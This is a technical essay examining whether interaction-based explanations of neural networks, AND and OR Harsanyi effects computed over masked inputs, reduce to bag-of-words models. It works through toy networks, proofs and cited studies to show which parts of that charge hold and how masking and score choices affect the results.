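# Are interaction-based explanations of neural networks bag-of-words models?

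## Interaction effects and bags of words

An interaction-based explanation of a neural network splits the score the network gives to one input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a sum of numbers. Each number belongs to a set of words or image patches and measures what the members of that set contribute jointly. A bag-of-words model, a much older method from text classification, counts the words in a text and ignores their positions. The two can look alike because a set has no order either, so {dog, bit, man} and {man, bit, dog} are the same set. This similarity has led to the charge that an explanation built from such sets treats a modern network as a bag-of-words model.

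The charge matters because of how people interpret these numbers. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model completes a physics prompt, and the words "laws", "of" and "motion" together add 0.41 to the score of the next word, "acceleration". The paper calls this a phrase pattern, but the 0.41 is assigned to an unordered set of words, whereas a phrase depends on their order. If the charge is right, the explanation cannot show whether the network used the structure of the sentence or only its vocabulary, nor can it show whether a network used the layout of an image. Other recent work applies the method to networks with some of their weights removed (*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, 2026) and to language models whose answers change with the wording of a prompt (*Evaluating and Explaining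 Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, 2026).

### Counting words and counting patches

A bag of words records how often each word occurs in a text and discards its position. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" both become the same list: "the" twice, "dog", "bit" and "man" once each. A model that receives only this list has to give both sentences the same output. In the simplest such model, the linear bag-of-words model, every occurrence of a word adds a fixed weight:

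$$f(x) = b + \sum_w c_w(x)\,\beta_w$$

Here $c_w(x)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in text $x$, $\beta_w$ is the word's weight, which is the same in every text and position, and $b$ is a constant.

In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) train a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates its weights from word frequencies, on three negative and two positive one-line film reviews. They then use it to classify "predictable with no fun". The classifier drops "with", which is absent from the training reviews. "Predictable" and "no" each add 0.53 to the log odds of a negative verdict, "fun" subtracts 0.85, and the larger share of negative reviews in the training set adds 0.41. The total is 0.62, so the verdict is negative. This is sensible, but the classifier never connects "no" with "fun", and "no" would add the same 0.53 in "no dull scenes".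 A common remedy for negation, which Jurafsky and Martin also describe, is to add the prefix NOT_ to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark before counting the words, so that the vocabulary includes a little information about word order.

A model can drop the fixed weights and still be order-blind, meaning that its output does not change when the same words are rearranged. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual and Position-Aware Factorization Machines for Sentiment Classification*, compare "this button is hard to push", a complaint, with "this is a hard case", which is praise if the case protects a phone. No single weight for "hard" fits both. Giving each pair of words its own weight solves this, and the model is then no longer linear in the words. It is still order-blind, because the pair "hard" and "case" gets the same weight in "a hard case" and "the case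 I bought is really hard". Wang and colleagues also make the pair's contribution depend on the distance between the two words. Their model then responds to many rearrangements, but swapping the two words of a pair changes neither the distance between them nor their joint contribution.

The more familiar extension counts n-grams, which are runs of n adjacent words. Counting bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words, distinguishes the two sentences about the dog, because only one contains "dog bit". In *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016) found that bigrams raised their classifier's accuracy by 1 to 4% on sentiment data. The gain is modest, presumably because the verdict of most reviews can be identified from vocabulary alone.

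Computer vision borrowed the idea and called it bag of features, or bag of visual features. *Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval* (O'Hara and Draper, 2011) describes the method. The software extracts descriptions of small local areas from many training images and clusters them, and each cluster serves as a "visual word". For a new image, it matches each local area to the nearest cluster and counts the matches. A large system of that period might have had 100,000 visual words and taken 5,000 local features from each image, so at least 95% of the counts would be zero. The counts keep some information about what each small area looks like but not where the areas were relative to each other. A model is arrangement-blind if its output does not change when the same patches are moved around. Spatial pyramids recover some coarse location information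 by also counting within each quarter of the image, and then within quarters of those quarters.

### Masking one input

All of these models begin with a vocabulary and a collection of texts or images, whereas the interaction method begins with a trained network and a single input $x$. The analyst divides the input into $n$ input variables, such as a word at a particular position, a phrase or an image patch, each of which is kept or masked as a whole. Masking a variable replaces it with a baseline value meant to carry no information. The masked state $x_S$ is the input with the variables in the set $S$ kept and all others masked. The kept variables stay in their original positions. If the analyst masks "down" in "sit down and take it easy", a placeholder fills the second position and "take" is still the fourth word.

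The network then runs on each masked state and returns a single score, $v(x_S)$. For a classifier this is usually the log odds of the correct category, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and for a language model the log odds of a chosen next word. The results depend on which baseline value and score the analyst chooses. Six input variables give $2^6 = 64$ masked states, which *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) lists from the fully masked input to the intact one. Each additional variable doubles the number of states, so analysts keep $n$ small.

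In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, the newest general account of the method, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) use ten input variables for both text and images. For text, they pick words or meaningful phrases from the prompt by hand and mask one by replacing its embeddings, the vectors that represent it inside the network, with a baseline embedding. For images, they divide an early layer of the network into a five-by-five grid of blocks, use the ten most active blocks as the variables, and never mask the other fifteen.

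### The AND interaction

The interaction effect of a set $S$ on input $x$ is an alternating sum of the scores of the masked states inside $S$:

$$I(S|x) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

$|S|$ is the number of variables in $S$. For a single word $i$ the formula gives $v(x_{\{i\}}) - v(x_\emptyset)$, the change in score when that word alone appears in an otherwise masked input. For two words it gives

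$$I(\{i,j\}|x) = v(x_{\{i,j\}}) - v(x_{\{i\}}) - v(x_{\{j\}}) + v(x_\emptyset)$$

Suppose a sentiment network reads the two-word input "not bad" and returns these (invented) scores:

| Words left unmasked | Score | Effect of that set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "not" | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| "bad" | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| "not" and "bad" | 1.2 | 3.7 |

The 3.7 is what remains of the full score after subtracting each word's individual effect. This is an AND interaction because it counts only when both words are unmasked. The calculation never runs the network on "bad not".

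In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) give "take", "it" and "easy" as an example of a larger set. Together, the three words push the output towards the meaning "calm down", and masking any one of them removes the whole effect. If a word instead adds the same amount to the score whichever other words are unmasked, as every word does in the linear bag-of-words model, all larger sets containing it have an effect of zero.

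### Universal matching

The effects add back up to the scores. For every one of the $2^n$ masked states,

$$v(x_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T|x)$$

In the table, 0.1 − 0.5 − 2.1 + 3.7 = 1.2. This is the universal matching property, and the proof that Ren and colleagues give in the supplement to their paper is short. Insert the definition of each effect into the sum on the right. The score of a smaller masked state $x_L$ now turns up once for every set $T$ that lies between $L$ and $S$, with a plus sign if $T$ has an even number of variables beyond those in $L$ and a minus sign if it has an odd number. If $S$ has $k$ variables that $L$ lacks, these signs total

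$$\sum_{m=0}^{k} \binom{k}{m}(-1)^m = (1-1)^k,$$

which is zero unless $k = 0$. So every score cancels except $v(x_S)$ itself. The AND effects are also the only numbers that satisfy all the equations at once: the empty set fixes the first, the single variables fix the next ones, and so on up through the larger sets.

Ren and colleagues take this as a guarantee that the explanation is faithful to the network, but the equations ensure only that the effects lose no information about the masked states of this one input. The proof uses no facts about $v$, so the equations would hold equally well for a transformer, a word counter or $2^n$ random numbers. They don't cover any other input, including the same sentence with its words rearranged.

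### OR interactions and sparsity

A table of $2^n$ effects is no easier to read than a table of $2^n$ scores, so the method explains the network only if most of the effects are close to zero. Its developers call this property sparsity, and using AND interactions alone can reduce it. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, consider the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", in which either adjective is enough to make the verdict negative. Suppose for illustration that the score is 0 with both adjectives masked and −2 with one or both unmasked, and that the rest of the sentence has no effect. The AND formula then yields −2 for "boring", −2 for "disappointing" and +2 for the pair. The +2 only corrects a double count, but a careless reader could take it to mean that the two adjectives together have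 a positive effect on the verdict.

An OR interaction describes the same behaviour with one number, −2, which counts when at least one variable in the set is unmasked. Li and Zhang compute it by removing variables from the full input $x_N$ instead of adding them to the empty one. For any non-empty set $S$,

$$I_{\text{or}}(S|x) = -\sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(x_{N \setminus L})$$

where $N$ is the set of all input variables and $N \setminus L$ is what remains of it without $L$. OR interactions, too, can reproduce every score on their own. In practice the analyst mixes the two kinds, writing the score as $v = v_{\text{and}} + v_{\text{or}}$ and applying each formula to its own part. Li and Zhang start from an even split, $v_{\text{and}} = \frac{1}{2}v + p$ and $v_{\text{or}} = \frac{1}{2}v - p$, and search for the adjustments $p$, one per masked state, that make the sum of the absolute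 values of all effects as small as possible. A penalty of this kind, known as a Lasso loss, drives many effects to zero. Universal matching survives the split. In the form that *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* states,

$$v(x_S) = v(x_\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} I_{\text{and}}(T|x) + \sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} I_{\text{or}}(T|x)$$

and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* includes a proof for the combined case. The price is that the scores alone no longer fix the effects; the fitting rule has a say too. Analysts usually also tolerate a small mismatch on each masked state, because that removes still more small effects. Zhang, Ren and Lou allow 2% of the average gap between the scores of the intact and the fully masked input.

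With these settings, the effects are sparse in every network Zhang, Ren and Lou tried, including image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and language models of up to 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences. Ten variables allow 2,048 AND and OR effects, but the average number above the threshold ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the network. The 100 largest effects plus a constant reproduced the scores of the masked states with an R² of 0.997. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) puts the usual count for language models at 50 to 150. It interprets AND effects as combinations of words that work jointly, and OR effects as evidence in which one word can stand in for another.

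Unlike universal matching, sparsity is a finding about networks, although the fitting contributes to it. Zhang, Ren and Lou trace it to two conditions: on average the score rises as more variables are unmasked, and it rises smoothly. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) had proved an earlier version that also assumed no effects for sets above a certain size. Sparsity is not evidence about whether a network uses word order, because a network that ignores order can meet such conditions as well as one that depends on syntax. Zhang, Ren and Lou also concede that AND and OR interactions are one possible representation of what a network computes, and that this representation is not fully equivalent to the network's function.

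### Where the method comes from

The game theorist John Harsanyi published the AND formula in 1963, in a paper on bargaining among many players. It calculates what is still called the Harsanyi dividend, the part of a coalition's payoff that none of its smaller coalitions accounts for. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University applied the formula to neural networks, with input variables as the players and the network's score as the payoff, and has produced most of the work on it since. The group responds briefly to the bag-of-words objection in the supplement by Ren and colleagues, who reject it because different inputs may activate different sets of patterns.

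Several better-known measures are repackagings of the same effects. The Shapley value, which credits single variables, splits each AND effect equally among the members of its set:

$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S|x)}{|S|}$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ that contains the variable $i$. The Shapley interaction index of Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens uses a similar sum for whole sets, treating each set as a single player. The Shapley-Taylor index keeps the AND effects up to a chosen set size and distributes the larger ones among sets of exactly that size. All three are computed from the same masked states of one input, whose words are never rearranged, so the question about word order applies to them as well. Faith-Shap is another member of the Shapley family.

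*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) presents a different method, Integrated Hessians, which measures interactions between pairs of variables using the network's derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input. The paper applies it to the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained transformer, rated the sentence positive with 98.2% confidence and showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A smaller convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions, such as "movie" with "bad", were mostly negative. The comparison distinguishes a network that handles this negation from one that does not, but it does not show whether DistilBERT needed "not" to come before "bad".

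Two terms in this literature can mislead readers who want to know whether these explanations ignore word order. The "order" of an interaction is the number of variables in its set, so a "third-order interaction" involves three words in whatever sequence. When Zhang, Ren and Lou report that low-order interactions carry over to new data better than high-order ones, they are comparing small sets with large ones. The other term is "permutation". Ren and colleagues prove that interaction effects satisfy an "anonymity axiom", under which a permutation leaves the effects unchanged. That permutation renames the input variables, and renames them in the score function to match, without changing the sentence that the network reads.

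## What the bag-of-words charge claims, and which parts of it hold

The charge that an interaction-based explanation is just a bag-of-words model runs three claims together:

- On one input, the explanation is a weighted sum of on-off indicators, one for each set of words.
- The weights are the same for every input.
- The weights ignore position.

The linear bag-of-words model, whose sets contain one word each, is a weighted sum with fixed weights that do not depend on word position. An interaction-based explanation is also a weighted sum, whatever the network does. Whether its weights are fixed and whether they are independent of position depends on the network, so these two properties have to be measured.

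### Why the explanation is always a weighted sum

Let $z_i$ be 1 if the analyst keeps input variable $i$ and 0 if the analyst masks it. For AND interactions, universal matching then becomes

$$v(x_T) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} I(S|x)\prod_{i \in S} z_i$$

The product is the on-off indicator of $S$, and the weights $I(S|x)$ stay the same as the masks change. OR interactions have a different indicator, but the explanation is still a weighted sum. This part of the charge is correct, and it can be confirmed without running a network.

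The explanation is a weighted sum, but that doesn't make it a bag-of-words model, because every function of $n$ on-off switches can be written as a weighted sum of products of those switches. Even a network that parses grammar perfectly would have an explanation of this form. The word "linear" causes confusion here because the sum is linear in the $2^n$ indicators but not in the $n$ words, since the indicator for a pair of words is the product of their two switches.

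Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, raise a related worry about their own group's method. In their example sentence, "he is a green hand", the set {green, hand} pushes a network towards the meaning "beginner". They concede that the effect of such a set could be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the numbers add up. They therefore check whether the same sets recur across many inputs, so that one dictionary of interactions covers them all. This is a sensible test of whether the sets mean anything, but finding {green, hand} in many sentences would not show how the network would respond to "hand green".

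### The same words in two orders

A toy network is enough to show that the weights can depend on position. It adds 1 for "good" and subtracts 1 for "bad", and "not" flips the sign of the word right after it. If the analyst has masked that word, "not" does nothing. The network ignores commas. Here are its scores on all eight masked states of two sentences, with the AND effects that follow from them:

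| Words left unmasked | Score in "good, not bad" | Effect | Score in "bad, not good" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "bad" | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "not" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" and "bad" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" and "good" | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| "not" and "bad" | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| all three | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

In "good, not bad" the effects are +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and +2 for {not, bad}, which total 2. In "bad, not good" the effects of "good" and "bad" are the same, but {not, good} has an effect of −2, so the total is −2. Both sentences contain "not" and "bad", but the effect of {not, bad} is 2 in the first and 0 in the second.

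No model with fixed weights on words and unordered pairs can reproduce this, because the two sentences contain the same three words and the same three pairs, and so get the same total. Adding a weight for the triple doesn't help, because both sentences contain the triple too. The best compromise is to output 0 for both sentences, which is off by 2 each time.

Fixed weights do work if the pairs keep their order. With a weight of +2 for the bigram "not bad" and −2 for "not good", the model reproduces the toy network exactly. So the toy network is itself a primitive counter of single words and bigrams. Its weights appear to change between the sentences only because the explanation treats "not bad" and "bad, not" as the same set.

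### Interactions do not imply word order

A network can have interactions between words without using word order. For example, suppose a model scores a text 1 if "not" and "good" both occur somewhere in it, and 0 otherwise. Either word alone scores 0, so the pair has an effect of 1. But the model ignores word order, so it gives "not good" and "good, not bad" the same score, and the pair has the same effect in both.

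The opposite mistake is possible too. A model that adds 1 for "good" only when it is the first word has no interactions at all, yet moving "good" changes its effect from 1 to 0. All four combinations exist:

| Rule for the score | Effects for sets of two or more words | Can rearranging the words change the effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Each "good" adds 1 | none | no |
| 1 if "not" and "good" both occur | yes | no |
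| "Good" adds 1, but only as the first word | none | yes |
| "Not" flips the next word | yes | yes |

The number of words in a set also doesn't show whether their order matters. A rule that requires ten particular words, in any order, produces an interaction of size ten.

A word's effect can change from one text to another even when the classifier ignores word order, so finding such a change doesn't show that the classifier uses order. Suppose a classifier averages its words' weights instead of adding them, and counts masked positions as part of the text's length. If "good" has a weight of 1, its effect is 1/3 in a three-word text and 1/6 in a six-word text.

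### When a rearrangement leaves the effects unchanged

What does separate the two kinds of network is recomputing the effects after rearranging the same words. Let $\pi$ be a rearrangement that moves the word in position $i$ to position $\pi(i)$, and let $x^\pi$ be the resulting text. If $S$ is a set of positions in the original, $\pi S$ is the set of positions where the same words now stand. The effects are unchanged exactly when the scores on all masked states are unchanged:

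$$I(\pi S|x^\pi) = I(S|x) \text{ for every } S \iff v(x^\pi_{\pi S}) = v(x_S) \text{ for every } S$$

Suppose first that the scores are unchanged. The effect of a set $S$ is a signed sum of the scores of the masked states inside $S$, where each sign depends only on how many words the state keeps. Each subset $T$ of $S$ corresponds to a subset $\pi T$ of $\pi S$ with the same number of words, so their scores have the same sign in the two sums. The scores themselves are equal by assumption, so the sums for $S$ and $\pi S$ agree term by term.

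Now suppose that the effects are unchanged. Universal matching rebuilds each score from the effects:

$$v(x_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T|x) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(\pi T|x^\pi) = v(x^\pi_{\pi S})$$

The proof uses only the definition of the effects and the universal matching property, both of which apply to any network.

The complete text is the masked state with nothing masked, so if shuffling a text changes the network's score, at least one interaction effect must also have changed. Experiments that only shuffle inputs and record outputs can therefore reveal that interaction effects changed, but not which ones.

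An unchanged score on the complete text proves much less. If "great" also adds 1 in the toy network, then "not good, great" and "good, not great" both score 0, but the first has an effect of −2 for {not, good} and the second has −2 for {not, great}. With "great" masked, the first sentence scores −1 and the second scores +1. An analyst who compared only the complete sentences would wrongly conclude that word order made no difference.

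The result is slightly weaker for the mixture of AND and OR interactions that analysts use in practice. If every score is unchanged, the fitting problem is also unchanged, but the procedure might return a different solution when several are equally good. Conversely, unchanged effects guarantee unchanged scores only up to the tolerance of the fit. If the explanation may miss each score by $\epsilon$, the scores before and after the rearrangement can differ by up to $2\epsilon$. With the 2% tolerance that Zhang, Ren and Lou use, they can differ by up to 4% of the average gap in score between the intact and the fully masked input.

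### The anonymity axiom

The anonymity axiom is about renaming the input variables, not moving words. But Li and Zhang, in their technical note on AND and OR interactions, gloss it with the remark that "interaction utilities are not changed by permutation", which sounds like an admission that the effects ignore word order. The formula shows why it is not:

$$I_v(S) = I_{\pi v}(\pi S), \quad \text{where } (\pi v)(\pi S) = v(S)$$

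The subscript shows which score function the effects are computed from. On the right-hand side, that is a new function, $\pi v$, defined by copying the scores of $v$ to the new labels.

Suppose the words of "good, not bad" are numbered from 1 to 3, and $\pi$ swaps the labels 1 and 3. The set {2, 3}, which is "not" and "bad", scores +1. After the relabelling, the same set is called {2, 1}, and $\pi v$ gives it +1 by definition. The effect is still +2, since only the labels have changed.

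Rearranging the sentence is a different operation, because it changes the input to "bad, not good" and leaves the network unchanged. With positions 1 and 2 unmasked, the input is "bad, not" followed by a placeholder, and the network returns −1. The effect of {not, bad} is now 0. The axiom holds for every score function, including ones that depend heavily on word order, so it is no evidence that the weights ignore position.

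### Different patterns on different inputs

Ren and colleagues reject the comparison with a linear bag-of-words model because different inputs may activate different sets of patterns. But this is also true of a bag-of-words model, which uses its weight for "dull" on "a dull film" and its weight for "lovely" on "a lovely meal". If the model also has fixed weights for pairs and triples of words, different texts will activate different pairs and triples. To rule out such a fixed-weight model, they would have to show that the same set of words has different weights in different inputs.

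The plain AND effect of a single word doesn't show how context changes the word's meaning. In both "the river bank" and "the savings bank", the effect of "bank" is the score with only "bank" unmasked, minus the score with everything masked. Neither run includes "river" or "savings", so the effect is the same in both phrases, even if the network distinguishes the two meanings. The distinction appears in the effects of larger sets, {river, bank} in one phrase and {savings, bank} in the other.

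The same is true of every set, since the formula for $I(S|x)$ uses only inputs in which every word outside $S$ is masked, so replacing one of those words cannot change the effect. If the analyst can mask every word, always uses the same baseline value and compares texts of the same length, then the weight of a set can depend only on its words and their positions. In that setting, the claim that the weights are fixed is true exactly when the claim that they ignore position is true, and if both are true, the explanation is a fixed-weight model of word sets.

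In practice, the weights can also change for other reasons. Analysts often choose about ten phrases as input variables and leave the rest of the text unmasked, so that text can affect every score. The OR formula starts from the complete input, so the effect of an OR interaction can depend on words outside its set. The fitting that divides the score between AND and OR interactions uses all the masked states, so it can also shift AND effects. Any comparison of weights across two edited prompts has to separate these causes from a change in position.

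Ren and colleagues' reply is right about linearity, though for a different reason from the one they give. The linear bag-of-words model has no effects for sets larger than one word. A network with substantial effects for larger sets is therefore not linear in its words, and an explanation that includes those effects does not present it as linear. But a network can be nonlinear and still ignore word order, as the rule about "not" and "good" shows, so the reply leaves the question of order open.

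### What the high fidelity score covers

Another possible defence is that the explanations match the networks too closely to be missing something as basic as word order. Zhang, Ren and Lou report a close match, with an R² of 0.997 from only 100 interactions. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the explanation's total squared error to the scores' total squared deviation from their average, so a perfect explanation has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average score has an R² of 0.

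The 0.997 figure covers a narrow range of inputs, however, because each explanation is compared only with the masked states of its own text or image. Ten input variables give 1,024 masked states, so reproducing nearly all the variation with 100 effects does show that those states can be summarised compactly. But masking can only remove "bad" from the end of "good, not bad"; it can't move it to the front, so a network that ignores word order and one that depends on syntax could both achieve 0.997.

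In the toy network, three effects fit the eight masked states of "good, not bad" perfectly, with an R² of 1. But when the same three weights are used to predict the eight masked states of "bad, not good", they give +2 for the complete sentence, which actually scores −2, and they are also wrong about two of the states with fewer words. The R² falls to −3, far worse than guessing the average every time, and the original R² of 1 gave no indication that this would happen.

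Masking does move part of the input in one of Zhang, Ren and Lou's experiments, which uses PointNet, a network that classifies objects from clouds of 3D points. To mask a part of a motorbike, such as the seat, they move its points to the centre of the cloud. But they then count that part as absent, so the experiment does not test how the network responds when all the parts are present in a new arrangement.

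Zhang, Ren and Lou concede that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the network's function, and this applies to word order. Ten phrases can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and an explanation covers the masked states of only one. Zhang, Ren and Lou also suggest that interactions in language tasks can be roughly interpreted as phrases the network has learned. That would fit {not, bad} in the toy network, where "not" has to come directly before "bad", but it would be wrong for the model that only checks whether "not" and "good" both occur. The interaction effect looks the same in both cases, so it can't by itself justify calling a set a phrase.

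### Who has pressed the charge

Ren and colleagues reply to the bag-of-words charge without naming anyone who makes it, and there seems to be no published critique or public review that makes it against AND and OR interactions specifically. The closest published criticisms concern Shapley values. They also apply to these interactions, because Shapley values are computed from the same masked states.

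Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, object that earlier Shapley work on text treats sentences as tabular data and gives no credit to word order. Their method credits each word separately for being present and for being in the right place, and estimates the second credit by reordering the text. They prove that without reordering, every word's credit for placement is zero and its credit for presence is its ordinary Shapley value.

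Lu and Datta demonstrated this on artificial data. They trained three networks to classify sequences of eight symbols, each by a different rule. A sequence is positive under the first rule if its first two symbols match, under the second if any two adjacent symbols match, and under the third if any two symbols match. They then explained the networks' classifications of 1,000 sequences such as 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, which are positive under every rule. The ordinary Shapley values were identical for all three networks, with the first two symbols sharing the credit equally and the others receiving none.

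AND interactions would do no better here. If the placeholder never counts as a repeated symbol, all three rules give the pair of 1s an effect of 1 and every other set an effect of 0. Yet only the rule that accepts any repetition ignores order. Rearranging the sequence distinguishes the three rules. The sequence 2 1 1 3 4 5 6 7 fails only the rule about the beginning, and 1 2 1 3 4 5 6 7 passes only the rule that accepts any repetition.

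Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *OrdShap* that attribution methods assume a fixed order and so mix up the effect of a feature's value with the effect of its position. In their toy example, someone draws items from a pile. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after a bag and nothing if it comes before, and a pair of gloves is worth 2 on the same condition. The sequence of three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves is worth nothing, because the hats come before the bag and the gloves don't make a pair, and every item has a Shapley value of zero.

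Every AND effect is zero too, because masking items can never put a hat after the bag. If the bag moves to the front, the sequence is worth 9, and each pair of the bag and a hat has an effect of 3. So a system can depend heavily on order and still have an empty explanation for a particular input. Hill and colleagues also found sensitivity to order in a network that predicts the length of a hospital stay from a patient's sequence of tests and medications. Reordering one patient's record, while keeping every entry the same, often changed the prediction from less than three days to three days or more.

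In *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023) argue that a symmetric interaction measures what a set of words adds in combination but misses asymmetric influence, where one word affects another more than the reverse. This is a fair objection to assigning a single number to a set, but it differs slightly from the objection about word order, because "not" could influence "good" more than "good" influences "not" even in a model that ignores word order.

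Researchers have also applied the phrase "bag of words" to the networks themselves, a claim that requires evidence about word order. Lu and Datta used order-sensitive values to conclude that a BERT model relied only on which words occurred, and not their order, when judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) reports that interactions between pairs of words weaken dramatically as the pair gets further from the word the model is predicting, and infers that models treat distant context as a bag of words. But weak interactions show only that the words contribute almost independently. Position may still matter, because a model can add up independent contributions and give each position its own weight.

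Quanshi Zhang's own group uses the phrase. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude that language models reach legal judgments through simple interactions of local tokens, "even just like a bag-of-the-words model". An earlier version, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), contains the same remark. The researchers tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 cases from each dataset. Two senior legal experts picked ten phrases per case as the input variables, and a group of 16 experts and volunteers marked which phrases were relevant to the verdict. Interactions among small sets of phrases dominated, and more than half of the interaction effects relied on phrases that should not have affected the verdict.

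In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, and then Bob kills Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM, a model trained on legal texts, correctly predicted "Assault" for Andy. But three phrases describing what Bob did affected that prediction: "with a shovel" contributed +0.93, "injuring" +0.19 and "death" −1.04. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised sensitive words instead of identifying who did what.

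That may well be right, and confusing two people's actions is the kind of error a bag-of-words model would make. However, the three effects nearly cancel, leaving +0.08, although larger sets also contain phrases about Bob. More importantly, the dominance of small sets isn't evidence that the model ignores word order, since {not, bad} is also a small set. Swapping the names Andy and Bob throughout the case description would test this directly. Each name occurs twice, so the bag of words would stay the same, and a model that ignores order would have to give "Assault" for Andy the same score, even though Andy would now have the shovel.

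## Choosing what to mask and what score to explain

Before swapping Andy and Bob in the case description, or reordering any other input, an analyst has to choose how to mask a word, which score to explain and which words to vary. Each choice can change the interaction effects even though the network stays the same. Some choices can make word order seem to matter when it doesn't, and others can hide a real effect.

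### Masking in place or deleting

In the masked states described so far, the kept words stay in their original positions. The alternative is to delete the masked words and close the gaps. The choice matters when the toy network, in which "good" adds 1 and "not" flips the sign of the next word's score, is given "not very good". "Very" scores 0, so flipping it does nothing, and this crude network gives the phrase a score of +1.

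| Words kept | Score, masked in place | Effect | Score, others deleted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "not" and "good" | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| all three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All other sets have an effect of zero. Deleting "very" moves "not" next to "good" and creates the phrase "not good", which is not in the original text. The −2 is the effect of that new phrase, and the +2 for all three words cancels it. Both sets of effects add up to the right scores, so universal matching does not reveal this problem.

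Deleting masked words cannot make an order-blind network look sensitive to order, because such a network gives the same remaining words the same score in any arrangement. But deletion can make a real order effect harder to find. When only one word remains, it is the whole text, so its individual effect cannot depend on where it stood in the original. Suppose "good" adds 1 to the score only when it is the first word. In "a good film", its individual effect is 0 with masking in place and 1 with deletion. After "good" moves to the front, its individual effect is 1 with either method. With deletion, the move changes only the effect of the pair {a, good}, from −1 to 0.

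Deletion also changes the length of the text. A classifier that averages word weights, with 1 for "good" and 0 for "film", scores "good film" at 1/2 and "good" alone at 1. Deletion therefore gives the pair an effect of −1/2. If words are instead masked in place, and masked positions count toward the length, the pair has no effect.

The argument for deletion is that it produces more natural text. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of decision models, therefore uses deletion by default and tries a mask token as a check. A mask token preserves positions, but left-to-right language models are usually trained without one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about zero embeddings and padding tokens, which such models never learned to treat as missing information. Its own model was trained with a mask token,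 so masking does not give it an unfamiliar input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes replacement with a mask token as free of such artefacts, which seems doubtful for a model trained without one.

For a test of word order, keeping words in their positions matters more than keeping the text natural. But this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a real network might skip the placeholder and treat "not", placeholder, "good" as "not good", which would bring back the −2.

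### Interactions that come from the score

A network that chooses among several categories first computes a number for each one, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. For category A, the log odds are

$$\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} = z_A - \log\sum_{k \neq A} e^{z_k}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of category $k$. The second term combines all the competitors in a nonlinear way, and this can produce interactions between words that the network merely adds up.

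Take three categories whose logits all start at 0. Word 1 adds 2 to the logit of B, word 2 adds 2 to the logit of C, and neither affects the logit of A. Each logit is then a linear bag-of-words model. The log odds of A are:

| Words kept | Logit of B | Logit of C | Log odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |
| word 1 | 2 | 0 | −2.127 |
| word 2 | 0 | 2 | −2.127 |
| both | 2 | 2 | −2.693 |

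The pair has an effect of −2.693 + 2.127 + 2.127 − 0.693, or about +0.87. Either word alone lowers the log odds of A by 1.43, but adding the second word lowers them by only 0.57 more, because another category is already much more likely than A. A nonzero effect for a set of two or more words therefore shows that the log odds are not linear in the words, but the logits may still be. With only two categories, the log odds are the difference between the two logits, so this problem doesn't arise.

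In a language model, the target token competes with every other token in the vocabulary for probability. Words that support different competitors can therefore appear to interact in the target's log odds, which could explain part of the 0.41 for "laws", "of" and "motion".

The +0.87 stays the same when the two words trade places, so it is not an order effect. But log odds can make an order effect hard to interpret. If reordering the words changes only the logit of C, the log odds of A also change, even though the logit of A does not. A raw logit is the better score for testing whether the words' contributions to one output are additive, or whether that output's logit depends on their order.

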